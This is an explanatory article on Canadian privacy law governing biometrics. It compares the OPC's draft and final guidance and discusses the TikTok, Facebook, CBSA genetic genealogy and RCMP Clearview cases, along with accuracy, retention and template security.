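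Under an exception in PIPEDA, a business can collect information without consent if asking would compromise the information's availability or accuracy, and if the collection is reasonable for investigating a breach of an agreement or of the law. This might cover the voiceprint of a particular suspect. It is much harder to apply to every caller or everyone who walks into a shop, because most of them are not suspected of anything.

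### Public images and undisclosed databases

The consent rule can apply even to a face that anyone can see in the street. PIPEDA's exception for "publicly available" information covers only the classes listed in a regulation, such as certain publications. In 2018 the OPC found that Profile Technology, which had reused millions of Canadians' Facebook profiles, could not rely on the exception because the profiles were not publications under the regulation.

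The draft stated more explicitly that businesses needed specific consent to extract templates from photographs or videos taken in public places or found online. The OPC now warns businesses not to assume that the exception applies. Since the regulation is no broader than before, a company that collects images of faces from social media would probably still need consent.

The draft required businesses and federal institutions that used biometrics for identification to tell people which databases their biometrics were being compared with. The OPC also dropped this requirement. Under the final text, a shop that checks faces against a list of suspected thieves should explain its purpose and say who receives the information, but it isn't explicitly required to name the list or say who compiled it. Someone wrongly placed on the list may not know whom to ask for a correction.

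### TikTok and Facebook

Six weeks after the final guidance, the OPC and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published *Joint investigation of TikTok Pte. Ltd* (2025). They found that TikTok had not done enough to keep children off its platform or to prevent the use of their sensitive information for profiling and targeting. According to the OPC's news release, *Joint investigation into TikTok highlights privacy concerns* (2025), hundreds of thousands of Canadian children use TikTok each year, although the company says the platform is not meant for anyone under 13.

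The regulators also objected to how TikTok explained its analysis of faces. New users would have "no reason to expect" this analysis and were unlikely to read the company's lengthy privacy policy, according to a passage quoted in Unpublished's *TikTok collected sensitive data on Canadian children, broke privacy laws* (2025). The OPC had applied the same reasoning to the mall directories. Michael Harvey, British Columbia's privacy commissioner, said he was struck by how elaborately TikTok profiled people and by its use of face and voice analysis combined with location data.

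The courts have examined meaningful consent in a Facebook case that does not involve biometrics. According to the legal clinic CIPPIC (2026), 272 Canadians installed the app "thisisyourdigitallife", but Facebook estimates that the app may have received data about more than 600,000. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 decision and held that Facebook had neither obtained meaningful consent nor adequately safeguarded users' data (Wall, *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision*).

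Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which heard the case on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision. According to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, the appeal concerns what meaningful consent requires and how closely an organization must monitor third parties that receive its data. The court's answers take precedence over the OPC's guidance. A lenient standard for consent would make it easier for a business to rely on its privacy policy, as Cadillac Fairview tried to do.

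### What authorizes a federal institution

In the draft for federal institutions, the OPC discussed collection, use and disclosure under the heading "Consent". It renamed this part "Lawful authority" in the final version, which is more accurate because an institution's authority to collect information under section 4 of the Privacy Act comes from its programs and activities. The institution does not need consent and cannot use it as a substitute for that authority.

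Consent matters more for where an institution gets the information and what it later does with it. An institution that will use information to make a decision about a person must collect it directly from them where possible. For example, if it can photograph an applicant, it must not take their picture from social media unless the applicant authorizes this or an exception applies. One exception applies when asking the person directly would produce inaccurate information or defeat the purpose of collecting it.

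The institution must also tell people directly about its purpose, its legal authority, the consequences of refusing and their right to complain to the OPC, among other things. The Act's exception for cases where openness would defeat the purpose also covers at least the duty to explain that purpose.

After collection, an institution can use or disclose the information without consent for the original purpose or one consistent with it. Other uses need consent or another exception in the Act. If an institution relies on consent, it must explain the consequences of refusing and any alternatives, and document the person's agreement. The OPC says that express consent is "always preferred" for biometrics, which is softer than the draft's "must almost always". The guidance also now says that institutions "should" offer alternatives, where the draft said "must".

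An institution must also complete a privacy impact assessment if it will use biometric information in a decision that directly affects someone. The assessment analyzes, in writing, a program's legal compliance and privacy risks, including risks that fall more heavily on particular groups. The institution should finish it before launching the program. Treasury Board policy requires the assessment, but the Privacy Act does not, so an institution does not break the Act by skipping it.

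### The border agency's DNA search

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) wanted to deport a former refugee who had become inadmissible because of criminal activity. He said he was Liberian, but Liberia rejected the claim, and an analysis of his speech suggested he was Nigerian. In 2017, while he was in detention, the CBSA took a cheek swab with his consent and sent it to FamilyTreeDNA, a commercial genealogy company with more than two million DNA profiles, hoping to find relatives who could confirm his nationality. The CBSA received information about hundreds of genetic matches and contacted a few, but the results were inconclusive, and it later released him.

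In *CBSA's use of commercial genetic genealogy in a deportation case* (2023), the OPC decided that the Canada Border Services Agency had authority to collect the DNA of a man facing deportation. Immigration law allows the agency to collect evidence of identity ("photographic, fingerprint, or otherwise") from someone facing removal, and the OPC read this as including DNA. The man argued that the agency had collected more than it needed, such as an estimate of his ethnicity. The OPC sympathized, but said that the Privacy Act requires only that the information relate directly to a program, not that it be necessary.

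The agency did need his authorization to get information about him from the genealogy company, but the OPC found that authorization invalid. He had signed a form stating that he had read the company's terms online, but he had no internet access in detention. He therefore didn't know that the company would keep his sample for 25 years or that he could take over the account at any time. The agency also broke the Act's disclosure rules by letting hundreds of strangers see his name and possible ethnicity.

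However, the OPC rejected his argument that he had consented under duress. He had feared that if he refused, the authorities would consider him uncooperative and detain him indefinitely. The OPC replied that the law on detention reviews worked this way, and that a difficult choice could still be voluntary. That reasoning may be legally correct, but it shows how little consent can protect someone in the state's custody. ICLMG's proposed bans on biometric surveillance would have applied regardless of consent.

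The man's genetic relatives had even less protection. The agency did not need their authorization because it was not making decisions about them, so the rule on direct collection did not apply. The OPC found, however, that the government's published index of personal information should have mentioned that the agency collected such data. The agency had obtained an internal legal opinion before the search but had not done a privacy impact assessment. It suspended its use of genetic genealogy in 2018 after media coverage.

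### The RCMP and Clearview AI

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) began using Clearview AI's face recognition service in October 2019. When the OPC asked in January 2020, the RCMP wrongly denied using it. After someone stole Clearview's client list, the RCMP admitted that it had used the service. In a special report to Parliament, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the OPC concluded that the RCMP had broken section 4 of the Privacy Act.

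The RCMP has authority to investigate crime, but the OPC reasoned that an institution's programs include only lawful activities, which do not include buying information from a company that collected it illegally. The RCMP had relied on Clearview's assurance that its images were publicly available. It argued that section 4 does not require it to check whether a supplier has obeyed the law, and that it lacks the expertise to do so.

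In its final guidance, the OPC tells institutions that they must ensure that suppliers of biometric databases collected the information lawfully. This principle is sensible, since otherwise police could pay a company to do what the law forbids. But the Act does not state it explicitly, and the OPC itself asked Parliament to amend the Act to clarify the duty.

The RCMP also kept poor records. It reported 78 uses of Clearview, but the company's logs showed 521 searches. The RCMP had said it used Clearview mainly to identify victims of child sexual exploitation, but only about 6% of the searches appeared to come from the unit that does this work, and the RCMP could not account for about 85%. It had told the OPC that it would complete privacy impact assessments before deploying face recognition. By June 2020, eight months after it started using Clearview, it had completed only a checklist for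 deciding whether it needed one. The RCMP rejected the finding that it had broken the law, but agreed to improve its training and its checks on new technology.

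## Accuracy, storage and security

An organization with valid consent or legal authority still has to make sure that its biometric system is accurate enough and that the information it stores is safe. Between the drafts and the final guidance, the OPC changed many of its instructions on these subjects, mostly from "must" to "should":

| Instruction | 2023 drafts | Final, businesses | Final, federal institutions |
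|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy or get an independent evaluation | Must | Should | Should |
| Minimize performance gaps between groups | No separate item | Must | Must |
| Prefer verification to identification | Must | Should | Should |
| Decide in advance when to pause the system | No item | Should | Should |
| Have people review significant decisions | Should | Should | No item |
| Limit how long biometric information is kept | Must | Must | Should |
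| Destroy samples after making templates | Must, immediately | No separate item | Should, once not needed |
| Delete biometric information on request | Must | Should | Should |
| Keep databases unlinked | Must | Should | Should |
| Encrypt biometric information | Must | Should | Should |
| Restrict staff access | Must | Should | Must |
| Test for security weaknesses | Must | Should | Should |
| Publish yearly figures on the system's use | No item | No item | Should |

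A change to "should" does not remove any duty in the two Acts. For example, PIPEDA still requires safeguards that suit the sensitivity of the information, so a business that stores face templates without encryption could be breaking the law.

### How accurate a system must be

PIPEDA requires personal information to be as accurate, complete and up to date as necessary for its purpose. The Privacy Act sounds stricter, because federal institutions must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information they use in decisions about people is as accurate as possible.

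The OPC says businesses and institutions must choose systems with acceptable error rates, and that accuracy should be higher when mistakes would have worse consequences. For example, mistaking a shopper for a thief may do much more harm than delaying a gym member at the door for a minute. The OPC also notes that systems that measure the body, such as fingerprint scanners, can recognize people more accurately than those that measure behaviour, such as typing.

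Neither final document sets a maximum error rate. A single limit is unlikely to suit both entry to a gym and a search for a criminal suspect, and error rates also depend on the threshold the operator chooses. But without a limit, a business can't be sure in advance that the OPC will find its system accurate enough. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" doesn't help much unless the vendor also says how often the system accepts strangers and how often it rejects people it should accept.

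The OPC also says organizations must minimize differences in performance between groups, such as people of different races, genders and ages. In explaining this requirement, however, it tells them only to avoid discrimination that violates human rights law, so it is unclear whether they must reduce a gap that the law allows.

The drafts had no separate rule on this. The OPC warned that a system might capture inaccurate information if nobody adjusted it to reflect the diversity of the population, and advised organizations to prevent errors from leading to systemic biases. In the federal draft, it also warned that errors could disproportionately affect certain populations. The BC Freedom of Information and Privacy Association, an advocacy group, was concerned about how the drafts represented marginalized populations, and its *FIPA submission to the OPC on biometric guidance* mentions racialized,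 LGBTQ2SIA+ and Indigenous people. The new rule covers race and gender but doesn't mention Indigenous people.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software, reported that many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces more often than white faces in one-to-one comparisons, often by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the algorithm. Developers have since replaced much of that software, so a buyer would need current results for the exact version on offer.

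### How false matches add up

The OPC's warning about errors in large systems applies especially to watchlists. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements from a real system.

Suppose a mall compares the face of every visitor with a watchlist of 1,000 suspected thieves. It has 10,000 visitors a day, and the software makes a false match once in every 100,000 comparisons. The system makes 10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million comparisons a day, so the mall should expect about 100 false matches, or roughly one for every 100 visitors. If five people on the list visit that day and the system recognizes them all, staff will receive about 105 alerts, and about 95% will be wrong.

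Now suppose that 10,000 people a day each claim an identity, and the system compares each person only with the template for that identity. Even if all of them were impostors, the mall would expect only one false match every ten days. Honest visitors can't cause a false match in this system, although it may wrongly reject some of them.

A difference in false-match rates between groups would make the watchlist's errors very uneven. If the rate were ten times higher for a group that made up a tenth of visitors, that group would account for about 100 false matches a day, compared with about 90 for everyone else. A visitor from that group would have almost a 10% chance of a false match on each visit.

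The mall could raise the match threshold, but it would then miss more of the people on its list. It could also shorten the list, since a list of 100 people would produce about a tenth as many false matches.

This is one reason to prefer verification. Another is that it can require less information. In the drafts, the OPC said an organization needed a specific justification for using identification where verification was viable. The final guidance only recommends considering verification first. Under either version, the mall could not use verification to find thieves, because thieves have no reason to say who they are.

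### Testing before and after launch

In the drafts, an organization's duty to choose an accurate system included testing it or obtaining an independent evaluation. The final guidance recommends testing before launch, on data similar to what the system will handle, because systems can perform differently outside a laboratory. Someone with suitable expertise should do the testing and check for differences in performance between demographic groups. Organizations should not rely only on the vendor's claims and should look for independent research where possible. The OPC was less demanding in the Rogers case, where it accepted that the voice system was likely to be effective although the evidence came from the vendor and Rogers's own experience.

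The guidance requires businesses to minimize performance gaps between demographic groups but only recommends testing for them, even though a business can't know whether it has minimized a gap that nobody has measured. It might be able to rely on someone else's test of the same software, but its own cameras, lighting and customers may produce different results. A business that skipped testing would have difficulty showing that it had met the requirement.

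Testing should continue after launch, because a camera's position, the lighting or a software update can affect accuracy. Before launch, organizations should also decide what would make them suspend the system, such as poor accuracy or unauthorized access. The mall might suspend its system if more than a certain share of alerts were wrong. The OPC added this advice in the final version but doesn't suggest any limits.

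The drafts did not address consent for testing on real people. The OPC now says that a business must meet all its privacy obligations during testing, including consent, even before it launches the system. However, a business does not always need separate consent to check that a vendor's system works as intended, because this generally aligns with the purpose for which people gave their information. It still has to consider whether people would reasonably expect the test. For federal institutions, such testing is generally a use consistent with the system's purpose.

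A vendor may want to use customers' faces to improve its product. *Guidance on assessing third-party service providers*, from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), advises businesses to find out whether a provider will use personal information for its own purposes, such as training an algorithm, and whether this requires consent. It also advises them to ask where the provider's training data came from, whether the technology has known problems with bias or accuracy, and what the provider has done about them. The guidance covers every kind of personal information and consists of best practices. It may still change, because the OPC published it on 10 September 2026 and accepted comments until 4 December, according to the OPC's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada releases guidance for businesses* (2026).

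### When the system gets someone wrong

An organization should have a procedure for false matches and for people whom the system fails to recognize. It should promptly offer them another way to identify themselves, resolve the problem, and take steps to stop it from happening again. It should also make sure that errors don't add up to systematic bias.

Businesses should not fully automate important decisions that affect people's access to products and services. For example, an employee could check a possible match before anyone acts on it. The person affected should also be able to contest the decision. In the mall, a guard would have to reject about 100 wrong alerts a day and still check the five correct ones carefully.

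The drafts recommended human review for both businesses and federal institutions, but the OPC left this recommendation out of the final federal guidance. Institutions must still check whether the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to them, which may partly make up for the omission.

The final versions of both documents dropped other advice on accuracy. The drafts said organizations must enrol people with clear images, assign each template to the right person and allow for aging. They also recommended an even higher standard of accuracy for classification, such as age estimation. A business that estimates ages now has only the general rule to follow, although the information in some of these systems is also no longer automatically labelled sensitive.

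People who want to know why a system rejected them may also learn less under the final guidance. The drafts advised organizations to be ready to provide details such as the system's confidence interval and the sample it relied on. The final guidance for businesses advises them to be ready to explain what biometric information they used and the reasons for the outcome.

### What the public can find out

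Robertson and Arroyo (2024), in *Submission to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, recommended that organizations disclose the vendor of their biometric technology, even if the vendor never receives anyone's data, because products may differ significantly in accuracy, reliability and bias. ICLMG wanted organizations to publish which technology they use, how they chose it and what safeguards they have.

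The OPC partly did this for federal institutions. In its final guidance, it advises them to publish an explanation of how a system works and what they have done to reduce bias and inaccuracy. Unless operational circumstances prevent it, they should also publish yearly figures on how many people's biometric information they collect and how well the system works, such as the number of positive matches and the rate of known false positives. These figures would not reveal unnoticed false matches, and the OPC does not ask for separate figures by demographic group.

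The OPC gives businesses no similar advice. It now says they should either name the service providers that receive biometric data or describe their type, whereas the draft said they should name them. Under both versions, a shop that runs purchased software on its own computers does not have to name the vendor.

ICLMG also wanted the OPC to state that intelligence and law enforcement agencies should follow the guidance, and that institutions should consider the limits on retention, accuracy and disclosure when they share biometric information under the Security of Canada Information Disclosure Act. The final federal guidance contains neither statement.

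### Collecting less and keeping it for less time

Organizations must use as few biometric characteristics as possible. For example, an organization that needs only points from one fingerprint must not collect prints from the whole hand or add a face scan. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner now tells organizations to consider accuracy when applying this rule, since an extra characteristic may reduce errors.

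The OPC recommends leaving the biometric template with the person, for instance on their phone, if this is the most secure option that still achieves the purpose. A thief who breaks into a central database could take everyone's templates at once. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership also argued that processing biometric data on a person's device greatly reduces the risk, because the organization may never need access to it. This approach works well for verification but not for a watchlist, which has to be available to the organization that searches it.

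A business must destroy biometric information it no longer needs, including copies on all devices, in cloud storage and in backups, but it may keep what its legal obligations require. The OPC gives no standard retention period. It has accepted keeping test-takers' fingerprint templates for five years, because the test results were valid for that long, and keeping employees' voiceprints for one month after the employees leave.

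The guidance uses "should" here instead for federal institutions. They also generally have to keep personal information for at least two years after using it to make a decision about someone, so that the person has a chance to see it, unless the person consents to earlier disposal. Someone who wants an institution to delete a face template quickly may therefore have to give up the chance to examine it later.

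The OPC also relaxed its rule on samples. The drafts required organizations to destroy a photograph or recording as soon as they had made a template from it. Federal institutions should now destroy the sample once they no longer need it for operational or legal reasons, and they may keep it for testing, human review or system updates. Businesses are subject only to the general limit on retention, which allows similar exceptions.

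There are practical reasons for this change. An employee can't judge a disputed match by comparing two templates, which are just strings of numbers. Templates also usually work only with the algorithm that produced them, so an organization that has destroyed its photographs may have to enrol everyone again when it changes software. But anyone who steals the photographs can make new templates from them, so keeping them weakens the protection that templates provide.

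If someone withdraws consent, businesses and institutions should delete that person's biometric information, subject to certain restrictions. This was a "must" in the drafts. For businesses, the change may matter less than it seems, because a company with no further use for a former customer's voiceprint must destroy it under the retention rule anyway. The OPC also dropped a draft rule that, in most cases, businesses checking identity documents during enrolment must look at them without copying or keeping them.

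A business that hires a provider remains responsible for information the provider handles. In the mall directory case, Cadillac Fairview's supplier kept millions of face representations without a reason. In its 2026 advice on providers, the OPC tells businesses to confirm how a provider and its subcontractors will delete information, including backups, and what will happen when the contract ends.

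### Protecting templates

People can change a stolen password but not their fingerprints. Biometric templates are also harder to protect than passwords. A website can store a scrambled version of a password and check whether the next attempt scrambles to the same result. But two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a biometric system needs a way to compare templates that are only similar.

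The OPC recommends considering several designs that help protect biometric templates. A "cancellable" template is a deliberately distorted version of the original measurements. The system distorts each new scan in the same way before comparing the two. If someone steals the template, the organization can revoke it and issue another with a different distortion. Using different distortions in different databases also makes it harder to link one person's records. Homomorphic encryption allows a system to compare templates without decrypting them.

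The OPC approved of a simpler design in its 2011 finding on the Graduate Management Admission Test, which business schools use. The system immediately turned palm-vein scans into encrypted templates that could not easily serve other purposes, and the testing organization stored them separately from other information about candidates. The fingerprint templates that the OPC had accepted for the Medical College Admission Test were stored securely as strings of letters and numbers. Rogers, despite its failures on consent, also protected its voiceprints well by encrypting them and restricting access.

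The OPC also suggests using a different template format for each system, so that nobody can use the templates elsewhere. This conflicts somewhat with its warning, in its 2026 advice on providers, that proprietary data formats can make a business dependent on one supplier. A business that follows the first suggestion may need contract terms that let it move to another supplier without enrolling its customers again.

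### Fake faces and voices

Attackers can also fool a system without stealing anything from it, for example with a photograph, mask, deepfake or synthetic voice. The drafts said organizations must prevent such spoofing, and mentioned liveness detection, which checks that a sample comes from a living person who is present. They also described attacks in which someone gradually improves a fake template or finds one that matches many people.

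In the final guidance, the OPC still warns about deepfakes and synthetic voices but no longer has a separate rule on spoofing. Organizations must instead review their security regularly to deal with new threats. The OPC also removed its recommendation to combine biometrics with another factor, such as a password or a card. This is odd because a second factor would help if someone copied a customer's voice. CIPL had pointed out that the federal banking regulator's Guideline B-13 requires banks to use controls that include multi-factor authentication, but it did so to defend using typing patterns without express consent.

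A Canadian standard covers some of what the OPC removed. The Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI), a non-profit body, first published its standard on biometric authentication in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Canada’s DGSI seeks feedback on national biometric authentication standard*. In *Canada adds PAD, PKC sections to national biometric authentication standard*, Burt (2026) reported in September that an update adds material on detecting fake samples and on public key cryptography.

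The review draft of the new edition, DGSI's *Use of biometrics for authentication* (2025), requires organizations to encrypt stored templates and keep the encryption keys separately. Organizations must also confirm during enrolment that the sample comes from a live person, protect their systems against spoofing, and delete information securely. For stronger authentication, a person's device holds the template and a private key that cannot be exported. A successful scan unlocks the key to sign a challenge from the service, which can then verify the person without a central database of templates.

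The published edition may differ from this draft, which had at least one unresolved problem. The draft required organizations to search for duplicate enrolments but also stated that systems with templates tied to a device could not do this. Its general rule on accuracy was that the technology "shall be accurate", so it doesn't supply the figure missing from the OPC's guidance. The standard is also about authentication, so it would be of little help to a mall with a watchlist. A national standard is normally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but the OPC could use this one as evidence of what adequate safeguards look like.

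### Security tests and breaches

Organizations should regularly test their systems for weaknesses. The final guidance adds that the OPC has recommended penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, at least once a year for federal organizations that hold large amounts of sensitive information. Some of these tests should be independent, and the organizations should also carry out thorough internal assessments every year. The OPC mentions this recommendation to businesses too, but does not say they must follow it.

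A business must report a breach to the OPC and the people affected if it is reasonable to believe that the breach creates a real risk of significant harm. Federal institutions use a similar threshold and report to the OPC and the Treasury Board Secretariat. The drafts said breaches involving biometric information would meet the threshold. The OPC now says only that they are highly likely to meet it when the information is sensitive, so an organization could argue that a stolen template is harmless if the thief can't decrypt it or use it elsewhere.
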